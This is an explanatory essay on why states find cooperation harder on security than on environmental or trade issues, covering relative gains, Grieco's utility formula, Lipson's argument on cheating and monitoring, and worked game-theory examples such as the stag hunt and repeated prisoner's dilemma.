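# Relative gains and why cooperation is harder on security issues than on environmental ones

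## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

States make agreements about trade, pollution, fishing, borders and weapons, but they agree more readily on some of these subjects than on others. Scholars of international relations often see the main difference as between security and everything else. They argue that governments can usually look for environmental terms that leave everyone better off, while on military matters each government must also ask whether the deal will leave a rival stronger and whether the rival will keep it. Realists, who see world politics as a struggle for power and survival among states with no ruler above them, emphasize the rival's strength most. Other scholars give more weight to the risk of cheating.

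States signed famous agreements on both the environment and security in 1987. In September, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, promising to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. On 8 December, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to give up a whole class of missiles.

Rivals can agree to limit weapons, even in a cold war, but they seldom do. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her definition is broad enough to include the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, contrast this scarcity with what states spend on their militaries, which was about $2.7 trillion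 in 2016, or 2.2 percent of world output. In principle, two rivals could negotiate the same outcome that an arms race would bring them and save what the race would cost.

### Anarchy, cooperation and depth

Most of the theory starts from anarchy, the absence of a government above states that could enforce their agreements. States can still cooperate under anarchy. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists arms control and tariff truces alongside arms races and trade wars. But a state cannot take a partner that breaks an agreement to a court with police behind it, as a company can with a dishonest supplier, so it must judge beforehand whether its partner will keep the bargain and what it could do if the partner did not.

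Cooperation here has the meaning Keohane (1984) gives it in *After Hegemony*, where it covers only cases in which governments adjust their policies to one another's wishes. If the policies that governments choose for selfish reasons already suit the others, there is harmony and nobody needs to negotiate. If the policies clash and nobody adjusts, there is discord. Cooperation therefore requires an actual or possible conflict. Keohane's example is trade between friendly countries. Someone who knew only the benefits of trade would expect harmony, but imports hurt particular industries, which press for protection, and protection pushes the costs onto industries abroad. Governments then negotiate to contain the quarrel. The partners need not be equals, and Keohane also counts adjustments that governments win by threats.

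*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) looks at the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Counting treaties cannot show how much cooperation there is, because a government can promise to do what it meant to do anyway. The paper compares states to school orchestras. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music, and states with a fine record of compliance may have picked easy treaties. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes, the situation on the day of signing or the trend in the years before it.

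By this measure, the security agreement of 1987 ranks as deeper than the environmental one, contrary to the simple story. Downs and colleagues class the INF Treaty among the deeper arms agreements, though with doubts, because the comparison relies on the behaviour of a Soviet system that soon disappeared. They regard the Montreal Protocol as shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

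### Three games that differ only in their rankings

Scholars study when states will cooperate using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest games, each of two players either cooperates (keeps to the agreement) or defects (breaks it). This gives four possible outcomes, and how each player ranks them determines what kind of game it is.

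Two bakers with shops on opposite sides of a village square discuss closing on Sundays. Closing counts as cooperating and opening as defecting. In the tables below, 1 marks a baker's first choice and 4 the last, with baker A's rank listed before baker B's.

Suppose the villagers buy the same amount of bread each week whatever the opening hours. A baker's best result is to open alone on Sunday and take some of the other's customers. The second best is for both to close, because both keep their customers and get a day of rest. The third is for both to open, because they share the same trade as before but lose the day of rest. The worst is to close while the other opens.

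| Prisoner's dilemma | B closes | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A opens** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B closes, A does better by opening (1 instead of 2). If B opens, A still does better by opening (3 instead of 4). B reasons the same way, so both open, and each gets its third choice when both could have had their second. The name comes from a story that Oye retells about two suspects. Each can go free by informing on a silent partner, though both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both talked. Repetition can change the bakers' choice. They face the same decision every week, so whoever opens this Sunday can expect the other to open next Sunday. If the shadow of the future is long enough, meaning that the bakers give enough weight to later Sundays when deciding today, each does better by closing.

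Now suppose that both bakers are worn out and would rather have Sunday off than win any customers. Each still fears losing customers by closing alone.

| Stag hunt | B closes | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A opens** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each player's top two outcomes change places. If A is sure that B will close, A prefers to close too, but if A has serious doubts, opening is safer. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of hunters who will all eat well if they hold their ring around a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) applied the parable to disarmament. General disarmament may be every state's first choice, and each may still arm because it cannot be sure of the rest. Talking about the problem can make it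 worse, since a hunter who voices doubts about his companions gives them a reason to doubt him. A player in the stag hunt defects only for protection, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma, as Jervis points out, can also gain by defecting.

In a third village, day-trippers fill the square every Sunday and buy more bread than the locals do all week. Each baker still most wants to be the only one open, but now prefers both shops open to both closed.

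| Deadlock | B closes | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **A opens** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The second and third ranks are swapped compared with the prisoner's dilemma. Both shops still open, but there was no bargain that both bakers would have preferred. A single baker with these preferences is enough to rule one out. Oye gives the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. Neither trust nor inspection could bring such governments to an arms control agreement, because neither wants one.

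Someone who sees only that a negotiation failed cannot tell whether the states had a shared interest in agreeing. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars had used them to explain. Building on this warning, Oye advised scholars to suspect deadlock before asking why states failed to act on a shared interest, and to suspect harmony before asking how they overcame the temptation to defect. This matters when comparing security with the environment, because arms talks may fail when a government simply wants the weapons and has no fear of cheating, while an environmental treaty may hold because nobody had much reason to break it.

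Governments can also get their own rankings wrong or leave out an outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum favoured building, but its author never mentioned mutual cooperation, in which neither side would build. Jervis thinks this omission strongly biased the analysis.

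### Two reasons to refuse a deal

Nothing so far explains why cooperation should be harder on security than on the environment. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* uses the prisoner's dilemma for both arms races and public goods, and clean air is a public good because a country's people breathe it whether or not the country helped pay for it. If states can rank the outcomes the same way in both areas, something else must explain the difference. Writers have offered two explanations, which they often treat as one.

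One explanation is that states dislike a rival's larger gain. Absolute gains are what a state gets from an agreement, whatever others get. Relative gains are what it gets compared with its partner or rival. Suppose a deal would bring one country $3 billion and its neighbour $5 billion. A government that looks only at absolute gains would sign, because $3 billion is better than nothing. A government that cares about relative gains would see itself falling $2 billion behind and may refuse, even if it is certain that the neighbour will honour the deal. Keohane, whose book defends the possibility of cooperation, allows that governments seeking high status, or other goods whose value depends on rank, may resist a deal that benefits everyone if it helps others more. If the dislike is strong enough, the government prefers no agreement, and the game is a deadlock.

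The other explanation is that states fear cheating. If the deal instead gave each country $4 billion, neither would fall behind, but either government might still refuse because it expects the other to take the benefits and skip the duties. How much this matters depends on the cost of being exploited, which is what a state loses if it keeps an agreement while the other side breaks it. Jervis thought that fear of this loss, more than anything else, drives the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. He explains why with the hunters. If going without food that day means starvation, a man will probably chase the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. He still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the worst one is now much worse.

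Inspectors can reassure a government that fears cheating, but not one that objects to the terms themselves. The second government wants a different division of the gains, or compensation.

In military affairs, the two motives are hard to separate because a secret weapons programme is both a violation and, if it succeeds, a gain over the rival. In Vaynman's account of the arms control dilemma, each side is tempted to seek an advantage over its adversary and can often develop new weapons in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, though an obvious answer, does not fully explain why rivals so rarely agree, since a state could prove its good faith by giving the other side enough access to its territory.

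The best-known version of the contrast was between security and economic affairs, not security and the environment. In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, Lipson (1984) traced the difference to the harm a partner's cheating could do and the difficulty of detecting it in time. Later writers grouped the environment with economic affairs. By 1996, Downs and colleagues expected their opponents to argue that trade and the environment both work differently from security. They had some sympathy for this argument but found the three areas less different than some might hope, at least in how much enforcement a deep agreement needs.

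Extending the argument from trade to the environment needs separate justification. A state can answer a tariff with a tariff against the offender alone, but it cannot thin the ozone layer over only one country. Downs and colleagues quote the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who argues that a state that retaliates by breaking environmental rules also harms all the states that kept them. If trade agreements hold because of the threat of retaliation, environmental agreements may lack the feature that made economic cooperation look easy in Lipson's comparison.

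This leaves three questions. When rivals fail to agree on weapons, is it because they object to the other's larger gain, because they fear cheating, or simply because one of them would rather have the weapons? Do the number and depth of past treaties support the claim that cooperation is harder on security? Is cooperation on advanced artificial intelligence, which may give military power to whoever leads but also endanger everyone else, more like cooperation on missiles or on protecting the ozone layer?

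## The realist case: states ask who gains more

Kenneth Waltz, an influential twentieth-century realist, argued that when two insecure states could both profit from working together, each has to ask "Who will gain more?" In a passage from *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the Open University quotes, he maintains that even large gains for both sides will not produce cooperation while each fears what the other will do with its added strength. He attributes this to the structure of international politics, so even two governments that wish each other no harm may turn down a profitable deal, because neither can count on the other's goodwill to last.

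### Why a partner's gain can be dangerous

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives the same fear from five assumptions: the international system is anarchic; every state has some means of hurting the others; no state can be certain of another's intentions; states want above all to survive; and they plan rationally for survival, though they sometimes miscalculate. No single assumption makes a state aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they lead states to fear one another, to rely on themselves and to want more power than their rivals have.

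Even friendly states care about who gains more, because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions. A government can count a partner's tanks and factories, but it cannot know who will govern the partner in twenty years. Mearsheimer calls alliances "temporary marriages of convenience". Germany and the Soviet Union joined forces against Poland in 1939 and were at war with each other two years later. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany as allies and became rivals soon after defeating it. He also points to Britain and France, which had been close allies of West Germany for decades but began to think about the dangers of a united Germany as soon as reunification came up. This last case is better evidence that allies fear each other than that such fear prevents cooperation, since Germany reunified anyway and all three countries stayed in the same alliance.

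A partner's gain can be threatening even if it isn't military. Armed forces cost money, and Mearsheimer argues that the relative size of a country's economy profoundly affects its military standing. A tariff agreement that makes one country grow faster than another can therefore shift the military balance years later, even if both keep their promises. He says security and trade can't be neatly separated because economic gains can pay for weapons, so he rejects the compromise view that states care about relative gains in security but only about absolute gains in trade.

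In its strongest form, this argument also weakens the distinction between security and environmental issues. A pollution treaty that held back one country's industry more than its rival's would shift power to the rival. Mearsheimer notes that his opponents had applied their theory to environmental issues, but he leaves those issues aside, partly for brevity. To explain why environmental agreements are easier, a realist has to argue from differences in how much of a gain turns into military power, how quickly and how surely. A limit on missiles changes the military balance directly, while cleaner air hardly changes it, although the cost of cleaning the air might.

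Mearsheimer mainly disputes the belief that international institutions, which he defines as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, can keep the peace. The scholars he calls liberal institutionalists, including Keohane, argued that such rules help states cooperate by exposing cheats early and making future dealings more valuable. Mearsheimer agrees that cheating is a serious obstacle, but he thinks relative gains would remain a problem without it, because a partner that keeps every promise may still come out of the deal strong enough to bully or attack. In his view, the most powerful states write the rules to suit themselves, and the balance of power explains most of what the rules seem to achieve. He treats NATO as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and credits Europe's stability to the balance between the two superpowers more than to the alliance itself.

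Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that this makes it hard to explain why governments invest in institutions at all. Keohane and Martin were not convinced by Mearsheimer's explanation that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer the rival theory. Keohane conceded more on relative gains. Mearsheimer quotes him as admitting a "major mistake" in paying too little attention to how states divide the gains.

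Realists still expect some cooperation. Mearsheimer thinks that rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect the existing distribution of power and address the fear of cheating, and he cites the superpowers' arms control agreements as examples.

### Grieco's formula

The political scientist Joseph Grieco made the argument more exact. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) accused Keohane and other institutionalists of misreading what realists mean by anarchy, which they took to mean that nobody enforces promises between states. For Grieco, it also means that nobody protects a state from attack, according to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, an unsigned study guide to his later book. A state without a protector therefore has to watch its strength relative to others.

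Grieco called such states "defensive positionalists". They are positional because they care about their place relative to others, and defensive because their main aim is to stop others from gaining ground. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's claim that preventing such advances is a state's fundamental goal in any relationship. Mearsheimer thinks every state would like to be the strongest in the system, whereas Grieco's states would settle for not falling behind.

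He expressed the idea as a utility function, a formula for how much a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. If k were zero, the formula would reduce to U = V and the state would care only about absolute gains. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies, because no alliance is certain to last.

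Rivalry and a history of conflict raise k, since both make the partner more likely to use its gain against the state one day. It also rises when the partner could easily turn that gain into military power. Knowt adds that k is higher when a state is already in relative decline and lower between old allies who face a common enemy. In an arms agreement between rivals, the partner is the most likely enemy and its gain is military from the start, so k should be high. In an agreement between friendly neighbours to clean up a lake, k should be close to zero.

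Nobody can observe k directly. If the only sign of a high k is that a state refused a deal, then k cannot explain the refusal. Grieco's list of causes helps because an observer can check for rivalry or decline before the negotiation starts. Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, follows the political scientist Robert Powell in arguing that scholars should explain the concern for relative gains as an effect of a state's security situation.

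### What the gap does to a bargain

Suppose countries A and B would each have 2 without a deal, while a proposed deal would give A 3 and B 5. A's utility from the deal is 3 − k(5 − 3), or 3 − 2k. Without a deal there is no gap, so A's utility is 2. A therefore refuses when 3 − 2k is less than 2, which happens when k exceeds 0.5, and the game is then a deadlock.

The deal creates 8 units in all, and the result changes if the two states can divide them differently. If each gets 4 units, there is no gap, so k multiplies zero, A's utility is 4, and A accepts the deal whatever the value of k.

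Other divisions fall between these two cases. If A receives x, B receives 8 − x and leads by 8 − 2x, so A's utility is x − k(8 − 2x). A gets 2 without a deal, so the smallest share it will accept is the x that makes its utility equal to 2, which is (2 + 8k) / (1 + 2k).

| k | A's utility from the 3–5 deal | A's decision on that deal | Smallest share of the 8 that A will take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Accepts | 2 |
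| 0.25 | 2.5 | Accepts | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Indifferent | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | Refuses | 3.33 |
| 4 | −5 | Refuses | 3.78 |

If B has the same k, it insists on the same minimum. With k at zero, the two could agree on any division that gives A between 2 and 6. With k at 1, A's share has to lie between 3.33 and 4.67. With k at 4, the range is very narrow, but both would still accept an even split. Concern for relative gains thus limits the divisions states will accept. It prevents a deal when the benefits cannot be divided and the side that gains more cannot compensate the other.

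Such compensation is called a side payment. If the only deal on offer is 3 for A and 5 for B, B can give 1 unit to A and make the result even. At a k of 1, a third of a unit would be enough for A to accept. B still ends up well above the 2 it would have had without a deal, so it has good reason to pay. Knowt gives the example of the European Monetary System, in which Ireland and Italy received subsidies for joining an exchange-rate arrangement led by the German mark. Escape clauses can also help, because a government that can leave or renegotiate when the gap grows too wide risks less by signing.

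A side payment requires the two governments to agree on how big the gap between their gains is. That may be manageable when both gains are in money. It is much harder when one country gets export orders and the other gets experience in building rocket engines, and each has reason to play down its own gain.

The example also depends on what happens without a deal, which Lieshout criticizes Grieco for neglecting. Grieco wrote that a state will decline to cooperate if it believes its partners are gaining relatively more. Lieshout answers that a state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The formula can handle his case if we include the no-deal outcome. Suppose refusing would leave A with 0 and B with 2. A's utility is then 0 − 2k from refusing and still 3 − 2k from the 3–5 deal. B is ahead by 2 either way, so A accepts at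 any k.

Lieshout also shows that the formula and Grieco's verbal rule can conflict. Under the rule, a state that expects 25 units while its partner gets 60 should refuse. With a k of 0.7, however, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it should accept if having no deal is worth zero. Lieshout takes this as a defect in the formula, but the rule may instead be too strict, since a state with a moderate k can reasonably accept a large gap in return for a large gain.

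The formula also doesn't fit the label "defensive", because a purely defensive state would get no utility from being ahead. The same k applies to a lead as to a lag, so in the original example B's utility from the deal is 5 + 2k, and B values being ahead exactly as much as A dislikes being behind.

### The Tokyo Round codes

Grieco tested the argument on trade between friendly states, using the Tokyo Round of world trade negotiations, which ran from 1973 to 1979. Governments had by then cut many tariffs but were using other means to keep imports out, such as product standards, subsidies and rules on public purchasing. The negotiators wrote six codes to restrain these non-tariff barriers, and Kemper (1980), in a World Bank paper, judged the results of the round a step in the right direction. Grieco's book *Cooperation among Nations* (1990) examines how the codes fared from 1980 to 1987, mainly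 between the United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union.

Some codes worked much better than others. The table follows Knowt's summary, which divides the subsidies code into its two halves. The sixth code, on import licensing, also worked well.

| Subject | How well the code worked | How the EC saw the division of gains |
|---|---|---|
| Customs valuation (how officials price imports for duty) | Well | Satisfied |
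| Countervailing duties (duties that offset a foreign subsidy) | Well | Satisfied |
| Anti-dumping (duties on goods sold abroad too cheaply) | Moderately | Satisfied |
| Technical barriers (product standards and tests) | Moderately | The US would gain more |
| Government procurement (public purchasing) | Moderately | The US would gain more |
| Subsidies | Badly | The US would gain more |

The Americans and Europeans cooperated closely on the first three subjects and quarrelled over the last three, as Grieco's theory predicts. On public purchasing, the EC resisted extending the code to state-owned companies. The United States had fewer of them, so American exporters would have gained many new customers and European exporters far fewer. On technical barriers, the EC read the code as narrowly as it could because it believed the rules favoured the American system, in which private bodies help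 set standards, over Europe's more centralized one.

Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked an agreement to close a loophole in the anti-dumping code because it would have let the United States and the EC keep their existing systems while preventing other countries from creating new ones. The three countries preferred weak rules for everyone. This fits the idea that governments compare their gains with those of others, but resentment of an unfair rule would explain their decision just as well as fear of American or European power.

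Grieco also tested the institutionalists' predictions. Their theory implies that states should cooperate better when they meet often, when the group is small, when its members are advanced democracies and when each member gains. The committees on subsidies and public purchasing were the most active but among the least effective. The purchasing code had the fewest members and only mixed success. The subsidies code had as many advanced democracies as the customs code, and it failed. The result on meetings is the least damaging to the institutionalists, because a committee may meet often when its members have a lot to quarrel about.

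### Cheating, lobbies and commercial rivalry

Fear of cheating could produce some of the same behaviour. If American private bodies set many of the standards, European officials may have objected to a lopsided result because they doubted that Washington could make those bodies keep its promises. According to Mearsheimer, Grieco found that worries about cheating did not account for how well the codes worked. The EC's opposition to greater transparency about subsidies supports Grieco's finding, since a government worried mainly about secret cheating would probably want more transparency.

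Refusing is less odd for a government that wants to protect its own farmers. In Knowt's account, the EC blocked limits on farm subsidies because it expected American gains to come at the expense of European producers and export earnings. That would be an absolute loss, so a government with a k of zero could have refused for the same reason, especially under pressure from farm lobbies. Managers and workers at state-owned companies had similar reasons to want to keep foreign suppliers out. *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations* (Milner 1992) reviews Grieco's book as part of a literature that looks mainly at the international system, and traces that literature's greatest strengths and weaknesses to its choice of methods. If domestic politics drives the results, a formula that gives each state a single k will miss it.

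The EC's actual gains are another difficulty for Grieco's explanation. Knowt reports that under the codes on purchasing and technical barriers the EC got more contracts and information than it gave, so by that count it was ahead of the United States. The explanation then has to rest on what European officials feared from stronger codes, which is harder to establish than what they had already received. One of the disputes over purchasing was about differences among EC members rather than the gap with the United States. The EC refused to count value-added tax in the value of contracts because its members taxed at different rates, and some would have had to open their markets more than others.

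Mearsheimer also cites evidence from other industries. Stephen Krasner's study of international communications found that governments worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. Michael Mastanduno found similar concerns in American policy towards Japanese technology. Mearsheimer presents such cases as a hard test for realism, because the United States had little to fear militarily from its allies and even benefited when they grew stronger. If relative gains mattered between allies, they should matter far more between enemies.

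That inference holds only if allies and enemies care about the gap for the same reason. Powell doubted that the EC's worries about American gains had anything to do with survival, and Mearsheimer agreed with him in a footnote. Grieco also counts commercial motives, such as wanting to help national companies beat foreign ones. He defended his position against Powell and another critic, Duncan Snidal, in a joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). If commercial rivalry alone can raise k, governments may bargain over the gap in any area where their companies compete, including environmental rules that raise costs for industry.

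## Lipson's argument: the cost of being cheated and the difficulty of checking

Even governments that don't mind a partner's larger gain may find it harder to agree on weapons than on trade. In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, published four years before Grieco's article, the political scientist Charles Lipson tried to explain why some issues allow extensive regulation and others do not. Scholars of the world economy had by then described many lasting sets of rules among states, and Lipson quotes Brian Barry's remark that economic matters leave "a good deal of room for stable expectations".

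Lipson argues that cooperation is harder on security issues than on economic ones because the risks differ. A state that cooperates on security while its partner cheats faces immediate and possibly grave losses, and it has more trouble monitoring what the partner is doing. Lipson accepts that the security dilemma requires anarchy, but he thinks it misleading to stress anarchy exclusively when so much economic cooperation exists alongside it. A lack of common interest does not explain the difference either, since rivals can both gain by limiting weapons, just as trading partners can both gain by lowering tariffs.

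Lipson knew that states may also care about rank, and he cites Martin Shubik's work on "games of status". But the cost of being cheated and the difficulty of checking would matter even to a government that cares only about absolute gains, so they can explain failed arms talks without Grieco's k.

### The loss from cooperating alone

Lipson built partly on Jervis, who had asked in 1978 why anarchy does not do more damage than it does. One of Jervis's main answers is that states are harder to destroy than people, and he borrows Adam Smith's line that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its partner does before responding, but a state that one blow could destroy has to decide before it knows this, and it may arm or even attack at the first ambiguous sign.

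Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could ignore small wars on the Continent and still have time to stop an aggressor who had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that foreign revolutions would encourage its own rebels. By the time it was sure that another state was an aggressor, it would already be in grave danger. Austria therefore claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs, which British leaders rejected. The harm from being exploited thus varies a good deal within security policy, so Lipson's contrast can only describe what is typical.

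Governments also disagree about how vulnerable they are. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

A stag hunt can show how much trust such fears demand. The numbers now measure how much a state values each outcome, so higher is better. Mutual cooperation is worth 4, exploiting the partner 3, mutual defection 2, and being exploited S. If p is the probability that the partner will cooperate, the two choices are worth:

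Cooperating: 4p + S(1 − p)

Defecting: 3p + 2(1 − p)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p is at least (2 − S) / (3 − S).

| Value of being exploited (S) | Trust needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 67% |
| −7 | 90% |
| −97 | 99% |

The ranking of the outcomes is the same in every row, but a government that is 70 percent sure its partner will cooperate would cooperate when S is 1 and refuse when S is −7. Larger gains from cooperation can offset this danger. If S is −7 but mutual cooperation is worth 12 instead of 4, the trust needed falls back to 50 percent.

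Jervis says the best situation is one in which a state loses little if the other side cheats but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down. Lipson quotes this in a footnote and adds that such situations "are more common, I think, in economic issues". This is his judgement, not the result of a count. Presumably he was thinking of cases like trade, where a government that cuts its tariffs and gets nothing in return may lose some factories and perhaps an election, but the country survives and can raise its tariffs again.

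Jervis also gives advice that Grieco's states would find hard to follow. He suggests that a state can encourage its partner to cooperate by increasing the partner's gains, and that this helps even if the whole increase goes to the partner. He adds in a footnote that the extra benefits must not make the partner better able to threaten the state later, a condition that will often not hold between military rivals.

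### Finding out in time

A large possible loss would matter less if a state could anticipate the cheating. Lipson calls the difficulty of monitoring a recurrent obstacle to security cooperation, and notes that opponents of SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, stressed how hard it would be to check compliance. Lipson attributes the difficulty to the features of particular weapons, the terms of the treaty and the limits of surveillance without inspectors on the ground.

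A state can see a rival's weapons and still not know their purpose. When Lipson was writing, the Reagan administration presented its new land-based missiles as a deterrent that would let the United States catch up, while others saw a possible first-strike weapon. Soviet observers could not tell which description was right by counting the missiles.

Trade barriers are usually easier to detect, because a tariff works only if customs officers charge it to importers, who will notice. But states had to make some barriers visible themselves, and Lipson regards making non-tariff barriers more visible to foreign producers as a major accomplishment of the Tokyo Round. Economic policy can also bring sudden shocks, mainly in monetary affairs. Lipson's most notable example is the United States' decision on 15 August 1971 to stop converting dollars into gold.

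Lipson quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that a state facing a potential enemy wants "grounds for confidence", not confidence for its own sake. Jervis suggests two ways to provide those grounds. One is inspection, which can relieve immediate worries and warn of later dangers, though it cannot guarantee that the other side's intentions won't change. The other is to split a large deal into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the last step before taking the next.

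The stag hunt with S at −7 shows how much the second method can help. Suppose states A and B divide their deal into ten equal steps, each carrying a tenth of every payoff. B is either honest, and keeps its side until it finds that A has cheated, or a cheat that breaks every step. If both states detect every breach at once, a cheating B can exploit A only on the first step. A then gets −0.7 on that step and 0.2 on each of the other nine, or 1.1 in all. With an honest B, A gets 4. If A instead defects from the start, it gets 2 from a cheat and 2.1 from an honest partner. Cooperating is therefore A's better choice if it is more than about 32 percent sure that B is honest, compared with 90 percent for the undivided deal.

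Slow detection removes most of this advantage. If it takes five steps to detect a breach, a cheating B leaves A with −2.5, and A could exploit an honest B for longer. The trust needed rises to 75 percent. Lipson's two reasons, a large possible loss and poor monitoring, thus make each other worse.

States can dismantle missiles ten at a time, but some dangers, such as a surprise attack, cannot be divided into stages. Inspection is also limited in military affairs because it may reveal the secrets of a state that is keeping its promises.

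### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, put more weight on whether states will have to deal with each other again. Axelrod, a political scientist, had studied how selfish players come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He and Keohane explain much of the cooperation and discord in world politics by how far states' interests coincide, how many states are involved and how much the prospect of future dealings affects what states do now (the "shadow of the future").

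They divide the shadow of the future into four parts: long time horizons, regular stakes from one round to the next, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when others change their behaviour. They found that military and economic issues differ more in this shadow than in their payoffs. A tariff war and an arms race may both be prisoner's dilemmas with the same ranking of outcomes, but the tariff war may be easier to end because the two governments expect to keep trading.

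The last two parts make the same point as Lipson does about monitoring. The first two add that a state may keep an agreement because it fears what the other will do next year, a motive the stag hunt left out.

In a simple repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 in each round if it exploits its partner, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 1 if it is exploited. Each state cooperates until the other cheats, then defects for good. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. It is lower when a government is impatient or the relationship may soon end.

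A state that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in the first round, a gain of 1, and 2 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 1 each time. The discounted losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ / (1 − δ). They match or exceed the gain when δ is at least (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or 0.5. If the states meet only once, δ is zero and cheating gives the higher payoff. Lipson adds, citing Wagner, that even a single game can produce cooperation if the players make an indefinite series of moves within it, because each can then respond to the other.

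Grieco's k changes the result even though the agreement treats both sides equally. With k at 1, exploiting the partner is worth 4 − (1 − 4) = 7, because the state values its lead of 3 as well as its own gain of 4. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection leave no gap, so they are still worth 3 and 2. The threshold becomes (7 − 3) / (7 − 2) = 0.8. In a single negotiation, concern for relative gains would not stop these states from accepting an even split, but it gives each a stronger reason to break the agreement afterwards.

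| Concern for relative gains | Cheat profits for one round before retaliation | Cheat profits for five rounds before retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | δ of at least 0.5 | δ of at least 0.87 |
| k = 1 | δ of at least 0.8 | δ of at least 0.96 |

When k is zero, the value of being exploited does not enter this calculation. Each state knows that the other will cooperate until someone cheats, so only the temptation to cheat matters. In the stag hunt, the victim's possible loss was decisive because neither state could be sure of the other. Lipson's first reason therefore remains important despite Axelrod and Keohane's finding. A government that fears a grave loss may never begin the long relationship that the threat of retaliation depends on.

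All these thresholds depend on the victim being able to retaliate. Suppose one successful breach leaves the victim unable to do so, and the cheating state gets 4 in that round and every later one. Cheating is then better by 1 in every round, whatever the discount factor. Patience makes cheating even more attractive, because a patient state gives more weight to later gains. The total advantage is worth 2 when δ is 0.5 and 10 when δ is 0.9.

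A state can rarely be certain of such success. Let q be the chance that a breach leaves the victim helpless, and suppose that a failed attempt leads to mutual defection as before. Cooperation then requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 / (1 − q). With a one-in-four chance of success, the threshold is 0.67. If the chance is one in two or higher, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

A severe enough punishment for failure can restore cooperation. If a failed attempt brought a payoff of −96 in every later round instead of 2, a state with a discount factor of only 0.1 would have no reason to try it, even with a 90 percent chance of success. This helps explain why, as Jervis reports, some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. Lipson saw the reverse in his own time. As each side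 grew more afraid of a pre-emptive strike, strategic cooperation became harder just when they most needed it.

Few breaches of an arms agreement would disarm the other side. A dozen hidden missiles would matter little between states that already had thousands, and the other side could discover them and respond. The model therefore gives a strong reason to expect trouble where one side might win decisively, but a much weaker reason to treat every arms agreement as hopeless. The problem hardly arises in trade, because a tariff may ruin an industry but leaves the other government able to impose its own.

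### What would make the environment resemble trade

Environmental issues work like economic ones only if a state that cleans up alone can bear the loss, and it usually can. If a country fits filters to its power stations and its neighbour does not, it has spent money on a partial result, but it can still defend itself and may have cleaner air at home. A low-lying island may face a much greater danger from other countries' pollution, but it faces that danger whether or not it keeps its own promise, so the danger does not come from cooperating alone.

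Governments must also be able to detect a breach and identify the state responsible. Tests may show that a river is getting dirtier without showing which of five countries upstream is to blame. Secrecy would then protect the polluting state much as it protects a state with a hidden weapons programme.

Retaliation is a harder condition to meet. Lipson cautions in a footnote that Axelrod's results on reciprocity apply to players who can treat a cheat differently from everyone else, not to the provision of public goods as such. In another note, he says that such goods are rare internationally and that states can often exclude those who do not cooperate. Clean air is one of the exceptions.

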